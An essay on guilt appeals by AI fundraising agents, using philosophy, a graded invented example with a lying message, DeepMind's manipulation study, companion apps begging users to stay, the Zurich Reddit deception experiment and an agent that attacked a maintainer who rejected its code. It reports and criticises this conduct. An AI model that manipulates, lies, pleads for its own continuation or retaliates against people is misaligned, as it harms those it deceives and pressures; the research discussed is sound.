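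According to utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to Singer's essay, most people instead regard giving to charity as "supererogatory", meaning good but beyond what duty requires. A tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant falls between that view and Singer's. It holds that everyone has a duty to help others but has some freedom to choose whom, when and how much. In a 1982 criticism of Singer, the philosopher John Arthur argued that people also have rights over what is theirs. Someone could save a life by giving up a kidney, but most of us don't think strangers are entitled to it.

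These views have different implications for existential guilt about being better off than others. If Singer is right, many people who feel it have misunderstood their situation, because they have done something wrong by keeping money they ought to have given away. Guilt about keeping it would be fitting, but guilt about their good luck would not. Someone who had given enough would have nothing to feel guilty about, even if they were still comfortable. If people are free to choose how they help, guilt may still be fitting for someone who never helps anybody, but it would rarely be fitting for someone who refuses one request.

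On either view, a charity will struggle to show that a particular refusal was wrong. Singer's principle doesn't require a gift to the river clinic if the same money would do as much good elsewhere. The clinic's agent may know that a woman gave nothing to the clinic, but it probably doesn't know whether she supports a food bank or sends part of her wages to a cousin. It would need to know a great deal about her life to be justified in accusing her.

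Singer and most of his critics would agree that it is wrong to walk away from a child drowning in a pond when nobody else can reach them. That helps explain why some fundraisers are tempted to make an ordinary request for money sound like a rescue that only the reader can carry out.

### Three ways to misuse guilt

An appeal can make people feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Suppose an AI agent raising money for a clinic tells a man who gives a tenth of his income to other medical charities that he has turned his back on sick children. Any guilt he feels as a result is unwarranted. The agent should withdraw the accusation rather than soften it, because a milder version would still be false.

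Guilt can also be out of proportion to a real failing. Suppose a woman promised the clinic ten dollars and forgot. She has reason to feel slightly guilty, and it is fair to remind her of the promise. But a message that compares her to someone who watched a child drown tries to make her feel far worse than she should. Nobody has an exact scale for guilt, and Singer would say most people feel too little of it about distant suffering. Still, forgetting a small promise is plainly less serious than abandoning a child whom nobody else can save.

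Manipulation is hardest to detect when the guilt is fitting but is used to stop a person thinking, because fact-checking the message won't reveal it. The agent might send the same woman a reminder at midnight, with a ten-minute countdown and the amount already set to fifty dollars, because it has found in tests that she doesn't check the amount when she feels guilty. The reminder is accurate and her guilt fits the broken promise, but the agent is using that guilt to get forty dollars more than she promised.

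One test is whether the appeal would still work after a delay. If the woman's guilt is fitting tonight, it will still be fitting tomorrow, after she has read the amount and thought about whether she can afford it. A charity that needs her to act before then should be able to point to a real emergency.

### One request in five wordings

An invented case shows where the accounts agree. The river clinic's agent writes to Ruth, who could easily spare ten dollars. She opened the clinic's last message and gave nothing. The agent doesn't know that she gives to a food bank every month. The clinic treats every child who comes in and pays for this from a general fund, so no child's treatment depends on her gift. The agent could send any of these five messages, the last one after Ruth had politely refused.

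| Name | What the agent writes | Why the agent chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | We treat 200 children a week for malaria. Each treatment costs ten dollars. | It tells Ruth what the money is for. |
| Argument | You could cover the cost of a child's treatment and hardly notice. We think people who can do that ought to. | It gives Ruth a moral reason to donate. |
| Contrast | Your own children have never had to wait for medicine. | Ruth gives more when something reminds her of her children late at night, so the agent sends it at 11 p.m. |
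| Pressure | You read our last message and gave nothing. I will write every evening until you put that right. | It raised the most from people who had ignored a message. |
| Lie | Sami is six. He will die tonight because you said no. | It raised the most from people who had refused. |

The next table shows whether each message is manipulative under each account. It uses the looser reading of the bypassing account, under which manipulation works on feelings instead of deliberation.

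| Account | Fact | Argument | Contrast | Pressure | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Hidden exploitation of a weakness | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trickery | No | No, if sincere | If the guilt is unfitting | If the guilt is unfitting | Yes |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

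Fact isn't manipulative on any of the accounts. Argument might make Ruth feel guilty, but it gives her a claim that she can examine and reject. Argument would be trickery if the clinic didn't believe what it wrote. On a strictly objective version of the trickery account, inducing a false belief can count as manipulation even when the speaker is sincere. If Singer's view of duty turned out to be mistaken, everyone who had sincerely argued for it might then count as a manipulator. This odd result is a reason to care about sincerity as well as truth.

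The Lie is the clearest case of manipulation, but the bypassing account handles it badly because Ruth may reason perfectly well from what the agent has told her. If a child really were about to die and only she could prevent it, she ought to help at once. The agent has falsely presented a request for a contribution as a pond rescue, and it relies on her good judgement to get her to give. This fits Renzo's claim that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons.

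The accounts disagree most about Contrast and Pressure, which contain nothing false. Pressure isn't manipulative on the hidden-influence account, because Ruth can see what the agent is doing. Whether it is trickery depends on Ruth's duties. "Put that right" implies that she did wrong by ignoring an email, which is doubtful given her monthly gifts to the food bank. If she had promised the clinic money, the same words might be fair, but the threat to write every evening would still be pressure.

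Whether an appeal is manipulative can depend heavily on things other than its wording. Suppose a volunteer sent Ruth the same sentence at noon, hoping it would help her imagine what the clinic's patients go through. Ruth might feel just as guilty, but neither the hidden-influence account nor the indifference account would give any reason to call the message manipulation.

The reverse can happen with Fact. An agent might test a thousand messages and send Ruth the plain one only because it raised the most money. On Klenk's definition that would be manipulation, since the agent disregarded whether the message gave her a reason. But an agent that *did* care about her reasons might have chosen the same message, so the message would pass Klenk's suggested comparison. The comparison seems closer than the definition to what matters for Ruth, who has learned something true and relevant.

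### Is manipulation always wrong?

Most philosophers think that manipulation can sometimes be justified. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an FBI interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is. Some would say that his manipulation was wrong to a degree but was outweighed by the lives he saved. Others would say that manipulation is usually wrong but wasn't wrong at all here. The difference matters if Irving could have got the answer honestly, because only the first view implies that he had a moral reason to prefer doing so.

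A charity that manipulates donors has a weaker defense than Irving, even though its money also saves lives, because Ruth isn't endangering anybody and the clinic could send honest messages instead. Turner and Rains found no sign that extra guilt makes appeals more persuasive, so the charity may also gain very little that could justify the wrong.

Manipulating Ruth could be wrong even if it didn't harm her. If she lost ten dollars, never learned the truth about Sami, and felt pleased that she had helped, many people would still think the agent had wronged her. Claudia Mills offers one explanation, that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and will use a good reason or a bad one as long as it works. An agent that ranks its messages only by how much money they raise comes very close to this description.

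### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

On the trickery account, a manipulator must intend to lead someone astray, and it isn't clear that an AI agent can intend anything in that sense. Klenk describes web designers who use software that tests several versions of a page and automatically adopts the most successful one. The winning version may contain a trick that no designer chose or even noticed. An AI fundraiser told only to raise as much money as possible could arrive at Contrast in the same way.

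One response is that manipulation requires intention, so the agent hasn't manipulated Ruth. But then the same message, with the same effect on her, would be manipulation if a human wrote it and not if a machine did. Dropping every requirement about purpose would count accidents as manipulation. Some philosophers take a middle position and say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like".

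People can manipulate others without realizing it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems to be why she gives them, although she doesn't consciously intend to make anyone feel bad. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, then manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan, and an AI agent without one could still be manipulative.

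Responsibility can also lie with the people behind the agent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intentions to an AI based on what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects they could have foreseen. Perhaps nobody at the river clinic asked for guilt, but anyone who tells an agent to maximise donations and lets it test messages on thousands of people can foresee that it may find their weaknesses. A manager who then reads Contrast, sees why it goes out at 11 p.m. and lets it continue can no longer say that nobody intended it.

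Klenk's account suits machines better because it can be applied to a message's function instead of anyone's state of mind. On this account, a sentence is manipulative if the agent keeps it because it raises money and not because it shows donors a reason to give. Klenk admits that a language model produces likely text and may never aim to reveal reasons. In that case, everything it writes would count as manipulation, including Fact. One way to avoid this result is to consider the whole system. An agent whose operators make it discard any message that lacks a true and relevant reason works differently from one that keeps whatever raises money, even if both run on the same model.

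### Measuring manipulation by AI

Researchers who test AI models need a working definition of manipulation even though philosophers haven't agreed on one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. The study separates the harm of being manipulated from the harm of any bad decision that follows. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to change people's views or choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some versions of the model were told to use manipulative tactics. Others were given only a hidden goal and were told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

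Another AI model then searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of the replies from models instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent of those from models given only the goal. Guilt was among the three most common tactics in both groups. An agent told only to persuade someone may therefore use guilt.

The extra manipulation had no visible effect on giving. At the end of each policy conversation, people could donate some of a bonus to a fictitious campaign group that agreed with them. When the model was told to manipulate, 14.7 percent donated, compared with 14.6 percent when it had only the goal. In a control group that read information cards, 12.1 percent donated. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. Conversations that contained appeals to guilt were also less likely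 to change people's beliefs or behaviour. As with the human persuaders who asked for gifts to Save the Children, the model may have turned to guilt when it was already failing.

These counts depend on how the researchers define an appeal to guilt. Their definition covers any attempt to make people feel that they have acted wrongly, or that they would be acting badly by *not* doing something, whether or not that feeling would be justified. By contrast, an appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates a real danger or invents one. So an accurate warning about malaria would not count as manipulative, but an accurate reminder of a broken promise could. An AI that put Singer's argument to a donor might well count as manipulative too.

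A rule based only on wording will forbid some fair appeals and allow some manipulative ones. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a fair conversation. The midnight reminder with the countdown might pass a check for false or accusing language even though its purpose is to stop the donor from thinking.

Human judges can't easily settle which appeals are manipulative. The AI model that did the searching agreed with experts on about 95 percent of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57 percent of harder ones. For a small number of the hard cases, Akbulut and colleagues also measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.15 between the experts and the AI, and −0.046 between the experts and ordinary people.

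Other recent work on AI uses different definitions of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says experts often describe it as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, which is close to the hidden-influence account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as exploiting weaknesses in people's judgement, often but not always covertly. Ruth fully understands the Pressure message, so a developer testing for hidden influence would probably let it through. A developer using Google DeepMind's list of tactics would probably flag it, and might flag Argument as well.

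## May an AI agent speak in a victim's voice, or plead for itself?

An AI agent can honestly tell donors what happened to a real patient if the patient has agreed and the facts are right, but it can't honestly claim to be the patient. It can also plead on its own behalf, as some chatbots already do when a user tries to leave, but such a plea gives nobody a reason to support a charity.

### Telling someone else's story

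Suppose Esther's son recovered from malaria at the river clinic, and she agreed to let the clinic tell donors about it. She probably pictured a leaflet that she could read before it went out. The clinic's agent might instead write 10,000 versions of her story, each opening with the detail most likely to move its reader, and then answer strangers' questions about her family. She couldn't review all of that in advance. Her consent would cover it only if the clinic had explained that an AI would retell and adapt her story, and told her how to make it stop.

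A mother who is asked for her story must also be free to refuse. Albrecht (2025) notes in *Does the United Nations need agents?* that people may answer questions differently when they see an aid worker as a gatekeeper to essential resources. Similarly, a mother who expects to need the clinic again may find it hard to refuse. The clinic could wait until the treatment is over and have someone who had no part in it ask her.

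Accuracy gets harder once donors can reply. If a donor asks whether the boy is back at school, and the clinic's notes end on the day he went home, the agent should say that it doesn't know. A language model can just as easily invent an answer, such as that he is top of his class. The agent also shouldn't present a boy who has recovered as a child in danger tonight.

A true story told with permission can still humiliate someone. The agent might find that donations rise when it says Esther begged for her bus fare, a detail she mentioned to a nurse in passing. A reasonable test is whether the clinic's staff would willingly read the message aloud to her. The clinic can't authorise the agent to go further than Esther allowed, because its only right to use her story comes from her. It can be stricter than she was, and leave out the bus fare even if she wouldn't mind. If Esther changes her mind,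 the clinic can remove her from all the agent's future messages the same day, which is harder with a leaflet.

### A refugee who doesn't exist

An invented beneficiary seems to avoid these problems, because there is nobody to embarrass. In 2025, the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research presented Amina, an AI avatar of a Sudanese refugee in the Metche camp in Chad. A language model answers questions using dozens of surveys, reports, news items and cultural works gathered by an AI system. Amina is mainly meant to help aid workers learn what refugees need when interviews would be slow or dangerous. But Albrecht also suggests using the answers to make a quick case to donors about whose needs should come first.

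Amina, an AI avatar, speaks in the first person as a fictional refugee from real violence in Al Junaynah. When a reporter for 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* asked how it came to be in the camp, the avatar described a terrifying escape from the town in June 2023 and said it was trying to keep its kids safe.

Albrecht tested the avatar on 20 questions from four surveys that were not in its source material, and it answered 16 correctly. With so few questions, its true accuracy on similar ones could be between about 58 and 92 percent. Survey answers also describe what is common among refugees, so even a perfect score would not make the story of the escape true.

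In *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, Albrecht (2025) reports other objections from humanitarian practitioners and mediators at a workshop on the avatars. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees can tell their own stories. Others worried that the avatars might play down real suffering. Albrecht replies that the avatars should supplement contact with refugees, not replace it, and wants refugee-led organisations from Darfur to have the power to approve or change the Amina avatar.

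That power matters because an invented person can't object. Esther can say that the clinic got her story wrong, or withdraw it. A real refugee can also complain about the food, ask for cash instead of blankets, or decline to look grateful. Amina will do these things only if its builders allow them. An avatar is also harder to justify in fundraising than in a survey during an epidemic, because a charity that works in a camp can usually find someone there willing to speak.

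A clearly labelled avatar might still be acceptable, much like an actor in a charity film. Viewers know the character is invented, and any guilt they feel can fit the facts about the real people it represents. But the avatar can't truthfully accuse anyone, because a claim like "I went hungry because you gave nothing" is false if nobody went hungry.

Herrero and Concannon, in *Toward a Framework for Responsible AI in Storytelling for Nonprofit Fundraising*, advise charities to tell donors when an AI has generated a story and to make clear that an AI's empathy is simulated, not drawn from experience. They also suggest that charities could avoid AI storytelling altogether when asking individuals for money. Charities may be reluctant to follow this advice because Talhelm's AI fundraiser raised more when it said "I".

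### Invented trauma on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post as invented people, without any label, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. One account claimed to be a man who had been abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman, and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

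A claim like this makes an argument harder to resist. The supposed survivor was writing about how much attention male victims should get, and few people would want to tell a survivor he was wrong about that. Someone who did might well feel guilty, even though the survivor did not exist.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that posters credited between 9 and 18 percent of the AI comments with changing their view, depending on the type of comment, compared with about 3 percent for ordinary users. These results cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts answered, because posts that had since disappeared from the forum were left out. The researchers also didn't compare comments with and without invented trauma, so nobody knows whether the trauma made the comments more persuasive.

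According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A loss of trust could harm real survivors, since other users now have more reason to doubt them.

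The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to obey the platform's rules, 404 Media reports in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers also had an AI guess users' age, race and politics from their old posts, and falsely told it that those users had given informed consent. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. A charity that invented survivors in this way would have a weaker defense than the researchers, because it couldn't claim scientific importance.

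### Pictures of nobody

Charities were making synthetic pictures of suffering before AI agents began asking for money. In November 2022, Furniture Bank, a Toronto charity that passes on donated furniture to people coming out of crisis, sent its donors a postcard with AI-generated images. The campaign was called "The Picture Isn't Real, But The Reality Is". Looking back in *Compared to What?*, Dan Kershaw of Furniture Bank says the only way to photograph this kind of poverty would have been to take cameras into people's homes and record families at their lowest point.

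Furniture Bank made one of the images from phrases that described its clients' experiences, such as "bare walls" and "children doing homework on the floor". The charity's *The reality behind closed doors* argues that AI images separate a charity's pictures from harm and exploitation. This is a good defence for individual clients, because classmates won't recognise any child from the postcard. The campaign's name also told donors that the pictures weren't real.

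The defence is weaker when the harm is to a group. Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine, calls charities' AI-generated images "poverty porn 2.0". In Briefly's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*, he objects that the images repeat the stereotypes of older appeals, such as cracked earth and children with empty plates. People who share a fictional child's race or country may find the picture degrading, and none of them individually can withdraw consent.

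A photographer can record only what is in front of the camera, although the choice of subject may mislead. An image generator doesn't need a real subject. An agent that tested pictures on donors could keep making the child in them thinner until donations stopped rising, and the final picture might resemble none of the charity's patients.

Hilborn Charity eNews' *The Ethics of Using AI in Fundraising*, an excerpt from a report by the fundraising think tank Rogare, asks whether Furniture Bank resolved the dilemma or raised further ethical issues. The charity could have photographed an empty flat it was about to furnish, or hired an illustrator, without exposing or inventing a client.

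### Apps that beg users to stay

Some chatbots try to make people feel guilty about the chatbot itself. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six apps that offer users an AI friend, partner or wellness companion. They tested each app 200 times, having GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then saying goodbye and recording the reply.

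The researchers classed 37.4 percent of the replies from five of the apps as emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently do without them. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or roughly 8 percent of all replies from the five apps.

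The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows four of the replies.

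| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 15.9 seconds | 45.6 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 seconds | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 seconds | 70.0 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 97.8 seconds | 43.0 |

The needy plea kept people for about 26 more seconds, but guilt doesn't seem to explain why. Participants' ratings of how guilty they had felt did not account for the effect of any of the replies. Good manners may explain it better. The researchers read 50 of the conversations that continued after the plea and found that 54 percent of the people answered politely, while 21 percent pushed back. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", and another told Jessie to take care of itself.

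The study's best-known figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, comes from the last line in the table, which works through curiosity. That line had no detectable effect on people's intention to quit. The needy plea gained less time and put people off far more, although the second experiment asked people about an imaginary app rather than one they used.

These participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually arises in close relationships, so someone who has confided in an app for a year might react very differently. They also note that companies earn more from these apps when users stay longer. A user who stays to comfort the chatbot therefore benefits the company that made it.

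A fundraising agent could make a similar plea by writing "They will shut me down if I miss my target". If that is false, the agent is lying, and if it is true, the charity created the threat and can remove it. Either way, whether the agent is shut down doesn't affect whether a child needs malaria treatment. Some AI Village donors gave partly because they liked the agents, and people are free to do that. But an agent that exploits their affection with this plea is asking them to rescue it from its own principal.

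### The agent that accused a programmer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun tried to make Scott Shambaugh feel guilty for rejecting its code. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting program matplotlib, had rejected the code because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then looked up his past work and published a blog post about him. Shambaugh's first account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026, copy in the AI Incident Database), quotes the post, in which the agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity and used what it had found to argue that he was "better than this".

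The post had both parts of a guilt appeal. It accused Shambaugh of a wrong and implied that he could put it right by accepting the code. Its central charge left out relevant facts. Shambaugh explains in a second post that he had reserved the task to help new programmers learn, and that the maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth making. About a quarter of the online comments he saw still sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post.

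The agent may not have acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged AI agent" and notes that humans had posed as AIs on a social network for agents. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a message that Shambaugh published and Longterm Wiki preserves in part, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went out. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent ran for six days after the post appeared.

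Shambaugh told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the operator's version of events is probably true. One piece of evidence is that the agent's account was active for 59 hours without a break, and no human could have supervised it the whole time. But the post took only an hour or two of that time, so someone could have stepped in to prompt it.

### Who may tell a donor off?

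A person can deserve blame even when you lack what philosophers call the standing to blame them. Many philosophers think hypocrites lack standing, so someone who never gives to charity can't complain when a friend doesn't either. Outsiders may lack it too. A stranger on a train who overhears that a man forgot his wedding anniversary has no business telling him off, even if his wife would be entitled to.

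An AI agent with no money of its own isn't a hypocrite for asking others to give, although it looks like one because it gives up nothing itself. Hypocrites excuse themselves from a standard that applies to them. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace sees this as an offence against people's equality, because hypocrites protect themselves from the criticism they direct at others. The agent isn't dodging a duty to give, just as a penniless man isn't when he urges the rich to give.

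The agent still differs from the penniless man. He knows what it is to need money, and if he accuses someone unfairly, they can blame him and he may lose friends. The agent risks nothing comparable. MJ Rathbun apologised to Shambaugh and went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh told Weiss that standing up against injustice is good when people do it, but that the same standards can't apply to a machine playing a role.

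Other philosophers, including Macalester Bell, deny that a critic's own faults take away the right to blame. A hypocrite's criticism may be true, and hearing it may do someone good. Ruth gave nothing to the river clinic, but whether she ought to give doesn't depend on whether an AI or a person asked her. Similarly, the argument in Singer's essay is no weaker when it comes from a source that has never donated. The agent's lack of standing is a reason for it not to reproach Ruth, but not a reason to withhold facts or arguments from her.

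An agent might also have standing to complain on behalf of its principal. A lawyer can demand payment of a debt owed to a client, and an envoy can protest an insult to somebody else. If Ruth had promised the clinic ten dollars and forgotten, the clinic would have a fair complaint, and its agent could deliver it. The agent would have to make clear to her that the complaint was the clinic's, and name a person who would answer if she disputed it.

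If Ruth promised nothing, the clinic has little standing to reproach her, and so little to lend its agent. It can't complain that she ignored an email, and its patients haven't appointed it to reproach strangers on their behalf. Even a patient would need a reason to single out Ruth. Any flaw in the principal's position also passes to the agent. If the clinic had received Ruth's cheque and lost it, its complaint would be unfair no matter who delivered it. If its operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun had no standing to borrow, because nobody had made the complaint it delivered.

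### When the agent asks a friend

Suppose Leah needs a $6,000 operation and lets an AI agent write to every contact in her phone. She is both the principal and the beneficiary, so she can decide how much to reveal about her illness. But her old messages also contain her friends' secrets, and she can't consent on their behalf to the agent using them.

Leah's friend Tom could delete a charity's email and forget about it, but if he ignores her request he will still see her on Friday. The agent may know that he has read the message and has just been on holiday. It can also remind him that Leah drove him to hospital last year.

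Tom might be right to feel some guilt. Friends owe each other more than strangers do, and a close friend who ignores a serious illness may be failing in a duty. But Tom might meet that duty by cooking for Leah or looking after her children, while the agent's only task is to collect money. Mentioning the drive to hospital is worse than asking for help, because it treats an old kindness as a debt. Leah would probably never mention the drive herself. If she asked Tom in person, she might see him hesitate, remember that he had lost his job, and change the subject.

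Her permission to raise money therefore shouldn't count as permission to call in favours. She should read any message that draws on a friendship before the agent sends it, and she should tell her friends that an agent is writing, even if they trust her less as a result. If Tom writes back to comfort her and the agent answers "I cried when I read this", he has confided in a machine without knowing it, and he may be more hurt by that than a stranger would be.

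The agent could also make it easier to refuse by writing to each friend only once, letting them give anonymously, and never telling Leah who said no. Leah might lose some small gifts, as the Chicago charities did when they offered a tick-box, but Tom could say no and still come round on Friday.

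## What do fundraising codes say about guilt and pressure?

The main British fundraising code warns against guilt when someone collects money face to face and when a charity encloses something in a letter. Neither warning applies to an AI agent typing to a donor. The code's general rules on honesty, pressure and persistence still apply and would prohibit the worst appeals, but the regulator would have to judge whether a truthful guilt appeal in a chat window is acceptable. The main American codes don't mention guilt.

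### Who the British code covers

The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to fundraising for charitable, philanthropic or benevolent purposes in the UK, including by charities not registered with the regulator. The code is not law, but the regulator usually publishes its findings when a charity breaks it, and can ask a registered charity to stop using the regulator's badge.

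The code does not cover personal causes, such as an appeal to pay for a pet's operation. It would not cover Leah, who let an agent ask all her friends for money towards her surgery, even though the agent had more private information about its donors than most charities have about theirs.

The code defines a "fundraiser" as a person who asks for money, so an AI agent isn't one. But the rules on honesty and pressure apply to the charity and to anyone it authorises to raise money, so a charity must still follow them when it uses an AI agent to ask for donations.

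### Pressure and honesty

Under Rule 1.1.2, which covers all fundraising, charities must take all reasonable steps to avoid intruding unreasonably on people's privacy, putting undue pressure on them to donate, or approaching them with unreasonable persistence. They must also accept a request to end an interaction. The river clinic's message to Ruth, "I will write every evening until you put that right", would clearly break this rule.

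The code doesn't define or quantify undue pressure, so milder cases are harder to judge than extreme ones. Charity Times' *Regulator finds CICs’ fundraisers placed ‘undue pressure’ on the public* describes an extreme case, in which complaints about street fundraisers included reports of verbal and physical altercations. The 2025 version of the code replaced many detailed rules with broad principles, partly so that charities could apply them to new methods without waiting for advice. After an investigation in July 2026, the Fundraising Regulator recommended that a charity "clearly define and quantify" undue pressure in its own training.

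The Chartered Institute of Fundraising, the professional body for fundraisers, suggests that fundraisers ask themselves whether they are comparing the donor with other people, and whether they are talking about the good a gift could do or about what will happen without it. The line "If you close this message too, you will know that a child went without" does badly on the second question because it talks about what will happen without a gift. But these questions are prompts for reflection, and ignoring them doesn't in itself break the code.

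The honesty rules are more definite. Under rule 1.2.1, charities must not mislead donors by leaving things out, being unclear or exaggerating. The code's example is a claim that a gift will help a particular child when the charity might spend it on something else. Rule 1.2.3 requires evidence for any claim that people are likely to take literally, including an implied one. Together, these rules forbid "Sami is six. He will die tonight because you said no". If the clinic treats every child anyway, they also forbid the line about a child going without.

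Rule 1.2.6 requires reasonable steps to treat donors fairly, so that they can make an informed decision. This could apply to an accurate message that stops people from thinking, such as the midnight reminder with the countdown. That reminder also relied on the donor not checking the amount, and rule 1.2.4 forbids charities from taking advantage of donors' mistakes.

Section 8 adds rules for fundraising messages:

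- **Stories.** A charity must be able to show that its case studies are representative of real situations. It must make clear if it has changed any details, and get permission from anyone whom readers could identify.
- **Shock.** It must not use shocking claims or images merely to attract attention, and should give a warning if it uses shocking content.
- **Frequency.** It must be able to justify how often it contacts people.
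- **Phone calls.** It must not ask for money more than three times in a single call.

The rule on stories would require the clinic to get Esther's permission before its agent wrote about her son. It might also let the agent invent a patient, if the clinic clearly labelled the character as fictional and could show that real patients were in the same situation.

### The two rules that mention guilt

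Rule 7.1.1 requires people who collect money on the street, door to door or on private sites such as shopping centres to behave in a way that reflects well on fundraising. One example of a breach is acting in a way that "tries to make potential donors feel guilty". Rule 8.1.6 prohibits enclosures that encourage anyone to donate "based on guilt or embarrassment". The glossary defines enclosures as items inside direct marketing sent by post, so a photograph in a text message doesn't count.

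*Code of Fundraising Practice 2025*, the Fundraising Regulator's comparison of the new code with the previous one, shows that both rules became stricter in 2025. The 2019 code told collectors not to "deliberately" try to make people feel guilty. The new code drops that word, but "tries" still suggests some intention, which is awkward to apply to an AI. The rule on enclosures, which used to cover gifts made "mainly because of financial guilt", now covers guilt of any kind. However, the 2025 code dropped a rule against causing fear or distress without a justifiable reason, though a similar rule remains in the separate code for non-broadcast advertising.

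The regulator has some room to apply the ban on guilt to a chat, because the code's lists of examples are deliberately incomplete. It could treat a harsh guilt appeal as undue pressure or as disrespectful. A charity could reply that the drafters mentioned guilt only where they meant to forbid it, and left it out of the rules that cover all fundraising. That reply is fairly convincing for one mild sentence in an honest message, but much weaker for an agent that keeps accusing someone who has already refused.

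The broadcast advertising code, as quoted by the Chartered Institute of Fundraising, sets a far broader rule for television and radio. An advertisement may not imply that people who don't support a charity "lack proper feeling" or are neglecting a responsibility. This comes close to banning guilt appeals, and it applies even if the accusation is true. It would also stop a charity from making Singer's argument in a television advertisement, because Singer holds that well-off people who don't give are failing in a responsibility.

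### Coins and umbrellas

The rule on enclosures began as a response to free gifts. In 2007 the Institute of Fundraising, which then wrote the code, consulted on its first rules for direct mail. UK Fundraising's *Three Weeks Left to Share your Views on Direct Mail Fundraising* (2007) reports that 82 percent of respondents to a poll on the institute's website disagreed with sending coins to possible donors.

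The Institute's rules, published in 2008, banned enclosures whose sole purpose was to bring in donations through "financial guilt". Printweek's *New code of practice outlaws 'guilt-tripping' in charity direct mail campaigns* gives coins and an expensive umbrella as examples. Charities could still send pens and bookmarks because these raise response rates. That is an odd reason for an exception, since charities presumably sent coins for the same reason.

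Financial guilt differs from the guilt that most charity appeals use. Someone who keeps an unwanted coin sent by a charity may feel indebted to it, although they never asked for the coin and have done nothing wrong. The charity creates this sense of debt to get a donation. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising's current guidance, *Direct mail*, still allows enclosures that deepen people's emotional engagement with the cause, as long as they aren't meant to make people feel guilty or embarrassed.

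An AI agent can produce unrequested gifts at almost no cost. It could send a donor a personal video or a poem about their late dog, then ask for ten pounds. This might make the donor feel as indebted as a coin enclosed in a letter would, but the rule on enclosures doesn't apply because nothing arrives by post.

The Institute had trouble enforcing its ban. In May 2009 it asked its 5,000 members to report bad mailings, anonymously if they wished (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *British Group Urges Members to Identify Unethical Fund Raising*, 2009). It particularly wanted examples of irrelevant gifts and heavy use of guilt (UK Fundraising, *Institute asks for examples of poor direct mail campaigns*). Stop Junk Mail (2009), a campaign site drawing on the magazine Third Sector, reported that in October the Institute accused 22 charities of poor practice but could only ask them privately to change.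 A month later, the site put the number at 16 and said that only four had agreed to change.

### Olive Cooke

Public anger about the volume of charity mail did more to change the system. Olive Cooke, 92, one of Britain's longest-serving poppy sellers, died by suicide in May 2015. According to UK Fundraising's *FRSB publishes interim report into fundraising practices following Olive Cooke allegations*, two national newspapers linked her death to charity letters and calls before the coroner had reported. Her family rejected any link.

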